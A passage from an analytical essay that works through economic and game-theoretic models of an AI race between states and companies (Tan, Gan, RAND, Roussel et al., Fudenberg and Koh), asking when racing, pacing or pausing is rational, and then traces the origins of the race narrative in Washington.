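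Prasad and Welch want the United States to increase its lead, but they make an exception if "existential safety concerns" about AI become "overwhelming". The next model gives conditions under which no danger, however big, outweighs the advantage, which seems to go against common sense.

### How the catastrophe drops out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a paper first circulated in December 2025 and revised the following May, the finance researcher David Tan looks at the last step of the race. Two states can each deploy an advanced AI system. The first to deploy is the leader and the other becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

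- *V* is the value of the system if it works safely.
- π is the probability that it does.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower.
- *D* is what a catastrophe costs each state.
- *I* is the leader's investment.

The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

If the system is safe, the leader receives most of the value and the follower receives the rest. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. Only the leader pays for the investment, and it pays in either case.

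A state prefers to go first when the leader's payoff is the higher of the two. The term −(1 − π)*D* appears in both, so subtracting one payoff from the other removes it. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, which is positive when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

The right-hand side is the race threshold, the value above which a state would rather lead than follow. It does not contain *D* because of Tan's cancellation effect, in which a catastrophe that both racers would bear equally drops out of the choice between going first and going second.

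Let *I* = 10, *S* = 0 and π = 0.8, so that the winner takes everything and the system has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The race threshold is 10/0.8, or 12.5. If the system is worth 20 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20, so leading is better by 6. If the loss is 1,000, they expect −194 and −200, and leading is still better by 6.

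All four of those payoffs are negative. Both states would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get zero. To find the value at which deployment is worth its risk, Tan sets the leader's payoff to zero and gets (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). This threshold does depend on *D*, rising from 37.5 when *D* is 100 to 262.5 when *D* is 1,000.

| Cost of catastrophe, *D* | Race threshold | Value at which deploying is worth its risk | Width of the suicide region |
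|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the suicide region. Within it, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more as the follower. The width in the table is the second threshold minus the first. Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts them in the opposite order, which would make the width negative, but its conclusion that a worse catastrophe widens the region is correct. The race threshold stays the same, so neither state becomes more willing to race, but racing brings an expected loss over a wider range of values.

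The cancellation requires only that a catastrophe harm a state equally whether its own system or its rival's causes it. Tan models two identical players, but the states can differ. Each compares its own two payoffs, so *D* would drop out of both calculations even if the United States stood to lose far more than China. Because *D* cancels, Tan proposes a penalty that falls on the leader alone, such as a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. This would raise the race threshold, but enforcing it between two states would require an authority that both obeyed.

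The assumption that the winner takes everything also matters a great deal. If the follower received 40 percent of the value, the race threshold would be 10/(0.2 × 0.8), or 62.5, and with *D* at 100 the suicide region would disappear. At an equal split, neither state would invest just to be first. A Lawfare article questions whether AI offers such a one-sided prize, since rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer what the leader learns, and in commercial markets little keeps customers with the first company to arrive. Prasad and Welch describe a race without a finish line, which also fits *S* = 0 poorly because its losers can recover.

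A catastrophe would also destroy the prize, so its probability still affects the race threshold, which is 12.5 when π is 0.8, 20 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.1. A version of Tan's argument for policy readers, published by the Lowy Institute, concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk". That is too strong even under Tan's assumptions. A state that follows the formula can leave out the harm a catastrophe would do, but it still has to consider how likely its system is to fail.

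### If the rival might hold back

Tan compares leading with following, but a state that waits may not end up following, because its rival may wait too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default, and so sets this possibility aside and rejects models in which mutual restraint can be stable. This assumption is premise 1, that rivals will build whatever we do, and adding one more variable shows how much Tan's argument depends on it.

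The following extension is not in Tan's paper. Let *r* be the probability that the rival deploys if we wait, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both states get zero. With *S* = 0, waiting is then worth −*r*(1 − π)*D*, while deploying is still worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The two are equal when

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

At *r* = 1 the middle term disappears and the formula reduces to Tan's race threshold. At *r* = 0, when the rival is certain to hold back, the formula gives the value at which deploying is worth its risk. Tan's two thresholds are therefore the formula's values at the two extremes of *r*, and the suicide region covers everything between them.

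| Probability that the rival deploys if we wait, *r* | Threshold when *D* = 100 | Threshold when *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 12.75 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0 | 37.5 | 262.5 |

With *D* at 1,000, a one-in-ten chance that the rival holds back triples the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. For the system worth 20, a state should go first only if it is more than 97 percent sure that the rival will deploy. With *D* at 100, 70 percent is enough. The worse the catastrophe, the more certain a state has to be that its rival will deploy before racing makes sense. The exception that Prasad and Welch make for overwhelming danger therefore holds unless *r* is exactly 1.

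Tan contrasts the AI race with the opposite extreme, a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its ability to retaliate deters the other side. The payoff from waiting is therefore about zero, which corresponds to *r* = 0 in the formula above, and the threshold for a first strike rises with the destruction a war would cause. On this account, deterrence worked because each side could count on the other to wait, which neither side can do in the AI race.

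The extension also changes Tan's forecast about "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that might frighten governments into slowing down. Tan expects them to have little effect unless they lead to new rules, because a higher estimate of *D* cancels out just as a lower one does. But if a state thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of holding back, raising its estimate of *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises its threshold from 15 to 37.5. A disaster that both governments witnessed might also lower *r*, since each would know the other had seen it.

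*D* cancels only if the two systems are also equally dangerous. A state that thinks its own program is safer has an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. By the same arithmetic, the case for racing is weaker if the rival would use the time we gave it to make its system safer. With *D* at 1,000, increasing the probability that the rival's system is safe from 0.80 to 0.82 would raise our threshold to 37.5, the same level as a one-in-ten chance that the rival did not deploy at all.

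In the suicide region the two states are playing a trust game. For the system worth 20, with *D* at 1,000, each state gets zero if both wait. A state that deploys alone expects −194, and one that waits while the rival deploys expects −200. If both try to deploy and chance decides who leads, each expects −197. Each state does best when both wait, but if it expects the rival to deploy, it does better by trying to deploy first. If the rival is certain to wait, deploying is better than waiting only when *V* is above 262.5, and the game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So in the region that gives Tan's paper its most alarming result, neither state thinks the system is worth the expected loss, and each would stop if it could be sure the other would too.

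### Racing when restraint would reduce the danger

In both Tan's model and the Oxford researchers' model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption. It models three American AI companies going through the same takeoff period as the countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. All three programs are dangerous at the same time, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three companies have at stake. A company that slows down therefore makes the others safer as well as itself. Premise 2 is false in this model, but the companies still race.

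Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Using more ends the takeoff period sooner but leaves less time for safety research. Gan defines the hurdle as the smallest reduction in danger for which a company would accept one more month of delay. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A total of about 1.39, for example, means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

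If a common rule set the same pace for all three companies, they would accept another month of delay whenever it removed at least 0.25 percent of hazard. This threshold reflects only time discounting, at 0.25 percent a month. A racing company would require a reduction of at least 8.3 percent, 33 times as much.

One is the hazard externality, the danger that a racer's speed creates for the others and that it leaves out of its own calculation. A company that speeds up endangers all three companies' stakes but counts only its own, a third of the harm. A month of delay therefore has to remove three times as much hazard to seem worthwhile, which raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for commercial leadership of the industry. Each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning, but the industry as a whole gains nothing, because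 one of the three will win however fast they all go.

| What drives the companies | Computing power for capability research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Contest only | 3.1 | about 37 | 33 |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. The probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, while removing it second eliminates only 27. Each force makes the other worse, because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm from speed will also give that harm too little weight when it chases the prize. Averaged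 over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference.

Finishing first brings a much smaller advantage in Gan's model than in Tan's. A company that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together. So racing through a very dangerous period can be rational even if it doesn't end in a decisive strategic advantage, and even for a racer that doesn't believe its own restraint would be useless.

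These results show how strong the incentive would have to be, but don't measure its actual strength. Gan again started from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for the risk at full speed, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies chose to spend that much. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month, and the contest explains less than half of the difference on average.

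Gan also models companies rather than states and counts only the companies' own stakes, whereas a catastrophe would also kill a government's citizens. If a government values their lives far above winning, the prize is a smaller part of what it could lose, and its incentive to race is weaker. When Gan lowers the prize from half of the total stakes to a quarter, the probability of catastrophe under racing drops from 75 to 49 percent. A government that agreed with Bessent that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead would have a stronger incentive to race. The probability also depends on the number of racers, and is 53 percent with two companies, which is closer to a contest between Washington and Beijing.

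Safety work does not remove the incentive to hurry. In Gan's model, when each company must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 percent, the racing companies raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the requirement allows. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule on speed with the same safety share. Slowing down unilaterally also achieves much less than a common rule.

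### Best for each, worse for all

In all three models, a racer that speeds up is making its best response to the others, but all the racers end up worse off than if they had all held back. In the Oxford example, two teams each have an expected payoff of 0.25, when they could have had 0.5. In Gan's model, the companies' chances of winning the prize are the same whether they race or follow a common rule. But under the rule they are far more likely to survive to collect it, and each company's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high, even after discounting for more than four extra years of waiting.

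Tan quantifies the conflict by calculating when a planner who cared about both states would deploy. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, once for each country, so the threshold is (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π when the winner takes everything. With the running numbers, this threshold is 62.5 when *D* is 100 and 512.5 when *D* is 1,000, compared with a race threshold of 12.5. Even a state that waited until deployment was worth the risk to itself would deploy too early for the pair. Tan's planner considers only these two states. A country with no AI program would suffer the same catastrophe with no chance at the prize, so counting its losses would raise the threshold further.

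In these models, a state is rational if it chooses well given its beliefs about its rival, even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a state is sure that its rival will deploy the system worth 20, with *D* at 1,000, but the true probability is 80 percent. Going first gives it −194, while waiting would have given it −160 on average. The state reasoned correctly from its beliefs, but its choice left it worse off by 34 on average, which is more than the system was worth.

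## When the same self-interest favours a pause

According to premise 3, second place is worse than first if someone builds advanced AI. Tan's model supports this, but a state choosing between first and second place has already assumed that somebody will build. A government that has not yet committed to a race has another option, in which neither side races. It has to compare the prize for winning with the danger of a race.

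### Before a race and during one

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled that earlier choice for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives up precautions for speed. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents the harm from dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

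If a rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so it is worthwhile only if that gain exceeds *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows our expected payoffs for a small and a large shared cost.

| Shared cost | Our choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | Baseline | 60 | 34 |
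| *c* = 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| *c* = 30 | Baseline | 60 | 14 |
| *c* = 30 | Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the cost to 30 turns it into a trust game, in which each country does best by matching the other.

But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better for us by 16 at either value of *c*. We lose *c* whatever we do, so it drops out of the comparison, as the loss from a catastrophe does in Tan's model. The two models therefore imply the same response to a rival that is certain to race. Their results seem to conflict because Tan studies which state deploys first once the race is under way, while Abraham and colleagues study whether to start racing when it is still possible that nobody will. A government could accept both results. With *c* at 30, it should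 accelerate only if it puts the chance of the rival keeping to the baseline below 16/30, or about 53 percent.

The RAND researchers also model the game over many rounds, any of which may produce AGI. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat restrains a rival only if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. A government that expects AGI within months has little to fear from later retaliation. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and suggests that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

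*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a joint pause to hold. Let *p* be the probability that a state's system causes a catastrophe, *V* the value of winning safely and *D* the loss from a catastrophe, with *V* and *D* both measured relative to a world in which nobody builds. A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*. At a 50 percent risk, the loss from a catastrophe only has to be greater than the value of winning safely. At 10 percent it has to be more than nine times as great, and at 1 percent more than 99 times.

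This rule leaves out the harm from losing the race, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has paused. A government that fears coming second has a reason to race against a rival that is racing, but not to refuse a joint pause it trusts. It would refuse such a pause only if it wanted the prize itself.

A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader could see superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author doubted that government officials take this into account. If they did, they would be risking their citizens' lives partly for their own benefit, and a pause could still be in the state's interest.

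### Pausing while the rival races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a state should ever pause while its rival keeps racing. Theirs is the model with a "Trust" case that The New Indian Express described. It uses four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when second place is as good as first, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
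- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

If there is no catastrophe, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*. In a catastrophe, both receive −*C*. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 15 percent if the winner was racing and zero if it was pausing. The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

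"Pausing" in this model means slowing down to take every precaution, and a state that pauses can still win. Suppose two states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both race, each wins half the time. If we pause and the rival races, our chance of winning falls to 18 percent, but our system is safe if we win, so global risk falls from 15 to about 12.3 percent.

The unilateral break threshold is the value of *C* at which this reduction in risk is just worth the lost chance of winning. If *P* is our chance of winning when both states go at the same pace, the threshold is

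*C* = 5.67 × *W* × (*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The factor 5.67 is 0.85/0.15, the odds that a racing winner's system is safe. In the example, the threshold for *C* is about 8.9. At a *C* of 10, racing is worth −1.075 and pausing is worth −1.044, so we should pause even though the rival does not.

If the rival is pausing too, a much lower *C* is enough. Applied to two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

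| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

These thresholds separate the paper's four "worlds". In Preemption, *C* is below the first threshold and both states race. In Trust, *C* lies between the two thresholds, and each state wants to do what the other does. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. Subversion occurs only if one state is ahead. The frontrunner then pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake it.

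When *W* is 1, a safe defeat is worth zero, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat, relative to how much better a victory would be. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead implies that a catastrophe would hardly be worse than defeat, which puts *C* close to zero and the two countries in Preemption. Someone who thinks a country could recover from losing the race, but not from extinction, would choose a far higher *C*. Premise 3 is therefore partly a claim about how bad defeat would be compared with a catastrophe, and a government that relies on it should be able to defend that claim.

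The break threshold also depends heavily on how much a pause lowers a state's chance of winning. If a state that paused had no chance, the rival's system would determine the outcome, the risk would be 15 percent whether or not the state paused, and *C* would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model. If we keep *W* at 1 and the risk at 15 percent, the threshold rises from 0.4 when the pausing state's chance of winning is 40 percent to 7.5 at 20 percent, 22 at 10 percent and 277 at 1 percent. Against a rival that is racing, the paper's result therefore supports careful development by a state that stays in contention. It gives little support to stopping altogether, although the paper presents it as a case for a moratorium.

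Abraham and colleagues find no break threshold because in their model both countries incur *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful country wins. That assumption fits a danger that comes from the race itself, such as war. Roussel and colleagues' assumption is more plausible for a loss of control over the winning system.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters by researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Much of this evidence concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas *C* measures how bad it would be. It is also weak evidence of what the people who would have to order a pause believe. Trump, for example,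 called the fear of AI "a hoax" four months after the paper appeared.

### When each side can respond

In the models so far, except RAND's repeated game, each state chooses only once. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University model competitors that can observe and respond to each other. Both papers are about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

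*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a slower speed, *g*. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The rate at which this disaster arrives, called the hazard rate, can be higher the further that firm is above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. A firm paces when it develops only as fast as the safety threshold rises.

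The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up the danger of racing forever from the safety threshold:

| Effective hazard | Outcomes that can last | Example: α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

Each cutoff is the hazard level at which the danger of going faster offsets the extra profit. When both firms race instead of pacing, each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the whole benefit of its own extra progress, (1 − *g*)α, so slowing down against a rival that never will is worthwhile only if the hazard is above that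 level.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, so it keeps racing. But two level firms would earn 0.40 each by pacing together, and they can sustain this because each would see the other speed up and could respond at once. In this model, quick enough responses remove the prisoner's dilemma, so two firms that start level at the safety threshold can pace whenever both prefer it to racing.

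If the firms start too far above the threshold, they may race anyway, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and leave them exposed to danger in the meantime. Pacing therefore becomes harder the longer both sides put it off. Faster safety research and greater patience make it easier to sustain. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a government that valued its citizens' lives would have a stronger reason to pace than the model implies.

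Hidden capabilities weaken the threat of a response. Suppose a rival learns about a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a delay *L*. A firm that races in secret can then build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other reacts. With *g* at 0.5, six months of secrecy produce a lead worth three months of full-speed development, and the firm keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing too. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing. Between the two, a long enough delay can make joint pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to shorten the delay. It is less clear whether two rival states could verify each other's pace.

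*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing a technology but cannot restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so once both firms stop, they are safe and keep the profits from what they have already built. If the hazard is high, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never develop the technology beyond a definite limit. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race forever, which would make disaster certain.

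The paper then adds a rival that might be "crazy" and never stop. Under Premise 1, the rival is certainly this type, whereas each firm in the model only assigns a probability to it. In one numerical example, the payoff is 10 if both stop, 1.18 if both race forever and 0.74 for a firm that stops while its rival never does. A firm that stops alone loses little compared with what both would gain by stopping, so the firms do not need much trust. If it takes two periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped, both can stop immediately as long as each sees at least a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. Below that, they race until disaster strikes. The 9 percent is not an estimate for Washington and Beijing, because the example assumes a 63 percent chance of disaster in each period of racing.

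Faster detection does not always help, because it also means a firm loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop. If both firms wait for the other, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8 percent, cutting the average detection delay below 2.3 periods rules out an immediate joint stop. An arrangement in which one firm stops first and the other follows becomes possible only when the delay is below about 0.6 periods.

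Some company leaders say they prefer a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. These answers suggest a trust game, although they don't commit either man to anything while no such pause is on offer, and neither speaks for a government.

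The AI researcher Katja Grace has long argued that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes. She distinguishes between a situation that rewards racing and one in which people merely race. In the first of Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges, the situation rewards racing. In the middle range, it does so only against a rival that is expected to race. In the highest range, a firm that never slows down is making a mistake, however many others do the same. The existence of a race is therefore weak evidence that racing serves anyone's interests, because officials and executives may be acting on a belief about the situation that nobody has checked.

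### How large the prize is

In all these models, a smaller prize makes a pause easier. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether finishing first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. It argues that progress may be continuous enough that level 30 AI would dominate level 15 but not level 29, whereas supporters of racing seem to imagine a level that lets its owner dominate anyone even one level behind. With more continuous progress, the winner would need a very large lead, which is hard to build if each further step takes more resources than catching up does.

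Military power also depends on manufacturing weapons in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. A rival that is falling behind can also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while only level 5 protects against the most capable states. If theft fails, the rival can turn to sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres.

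People who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI will speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". If each system can design a more efficient successor, a short lead in time could become a huge lead in capability. A leader six months ahead of a follower on the same path is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such an acceleration could produce large leads. They consider it an open question whether the gains would continue or soon diminish, and this is the main point on which the two sides disagree.

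A larger prize would not necessarily make racing a better choice. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main assumptions behind an American race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude from these assumptions that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. If a Chinese victory would threaten American survival, an American victory would threaten China's, and each country would have a reason to attack before the other finished. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

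If nuclear deterrence still works, it would stop China from attacking, as a supporter of racing could argue. But China's own nuclear weapons would also limit what an American winner could force it to accept, so the advantage would be less than decisive. If advanced AI would make China's nuclear weapons useless, the advantage would be as large as supporters think, but China would have even more reason to act before it lost them.

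Others say that the AI race has no finish line, and Prasad and Welch took that view while also arguing for competing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the word "race" implies a definite goal, and that only a decisive advantage could provide one. Without such an advantage, the winner cannot dominate the loser, who may catch up. They add that the danger has no clear end either. Winning would not by itself make anyone safe, because a state could control its first AGI and then lose control of a later, more powerful system.

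The loser's system could also remain dangerous, although Tan and Roussel et al. both assume a single winner. The LessWrong post's author says in a comment that if a loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, pausing is best for both sides over a range of high risks. Roussel et al. acknowledge that a loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, but leave that case to later work.

None of this shows that a state should stop while its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, but a state that holds back alone gets 0, so racing is still the best reply to a racing rival. They accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a policy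 that depends less on guessing the outcome. They want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient and prepare for rivals' military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

### What a lead can buy

The United States has a lead, which Trump and Sacks put at between six months and a year, so it can be more cautious than a state that is level with its rival. The next table applies the formula for the unilateral break threshold to states in different positions, with *W* set to 1 and σ to 0.1.

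| Our chance of winning if both go at the same pace | Our chance if only we pause | Value of *C* above which we should pause anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 47% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 18% | 8.9 |
| 20% | 5% | 14.8 |

A clear frontrunner should pause even if its rival keeps racing and the harm from a catastrophe would only slightly exceed the benefit of winning. A clear lead can also make a joint pause more stable. When the odds of winning are 80 to 20, both states pause if *C* is above about 3.1. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers a small chance of a safe win to a larger chance of a dangerous one. If the states are evenly matched, *C* has to reach 8.9 before a joint pause is the only stable outcome.

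These figures depend on how much the precautions slow a state down, which nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state gives up 0.15 units of capability to remove a 15 percent risk. Some precautions may cost money without causing delay. In Gan's model of two countries, the leader can lower global risk without delaying its own finish if it moves computing power from customers to safety research. This result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger.

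The value of precautions that do take time depends partly on how much researchers learn during the delay. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need the most capable models to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would hold up safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer that cannot stop when a model fails them. Better models do little to speed up legislatures or treaty negotiations.

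Gan's illustrative figure, that 36 percent of the danger would remain after a year of safety research, lets us estimate roughly how much a lead could reduce the danger. If the danger falls by the same proportion each month, 77 percent of it would remain after three extra months, 60 percent after six and 46 percent after nine. The real rate could be much higher or lower.

The number of those months that the leader could give up and still win depends on how large a lead it needs at the end. If a very small lead is decisive, a country that is nine months ahead could spend eight of those months on safety and still win. If a decisive advantage takes a lead of several years, the same country is not close to having one, and has little to lose by slowing down unless its lead is about to grow. Sacks's claim that "every month counts" is most convincing if the lead a country needs is close to the one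 it has, or if a month's lead now would turn into a much longer one later, and he would have to show that one of these is true.

The leader also has to allow for error in its estimate of its lead. Suppose the United States believes it is six months ahead but could be wrong by three months. If a tiny lead is enough to win and China does not speed up in response, the United States could still spend about three months on precautions.

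## Whether rivals would proceed regardless

A leading state that gives up part of its lead to take precautions is relying on a guess about how its rival will react. Premise 1 assumes that rivals will build advanced AI whatever we do. Nobody has been able to test this assumption, because China has so far competed only with a United States that was building quickly. China's behavior in that race is not direct evidence of what it would do if the United States held back.

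Critics reply that acting on the premise makes it true. This could happen in two ways. First, American racing and talk of racing may convince Chinese leaders that they have to race too. Second, Chinese developers build on methods, models and knowledge that American developers produce. Either could happen without the other. Even if China wanted superintelligence for its own reasons, it would advance more slowly with less American work to copy.

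### The race narrative in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned senators that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

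The idea has influenced policy since 2021, when a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After the release of ChatGPT a month later, Transformer reports, three beliefs became popular in policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

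Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says that people had long talked about an AI race without specifying whether they meant a race for world domination or ordinary economic competition. The idea of a race for world domination became prominent in 2024, with essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz argues that following the recommendation might trigger the race the commission thought it was responding to.

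The Biden administration cited the AI race as a reason to restrict exports, while the Trump administration cited it as a reason to remove regulations and sell American technology as widely as possible. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Appeals to the race make many policies easier to justify, but they give officials little guidance because they can support both restricting chip sales and expanding them.

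The companies' interest in the story doesn't make it false, and Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe it. But Washington has misjudged a rival's program before. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which summarizes a *Foreign Policy* article. The Soviet Union had only a handful. The Air Force had based its forecast on what Soviet factories could produce rather than what Soviet leaders had decided to build.

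### What China is trying to build

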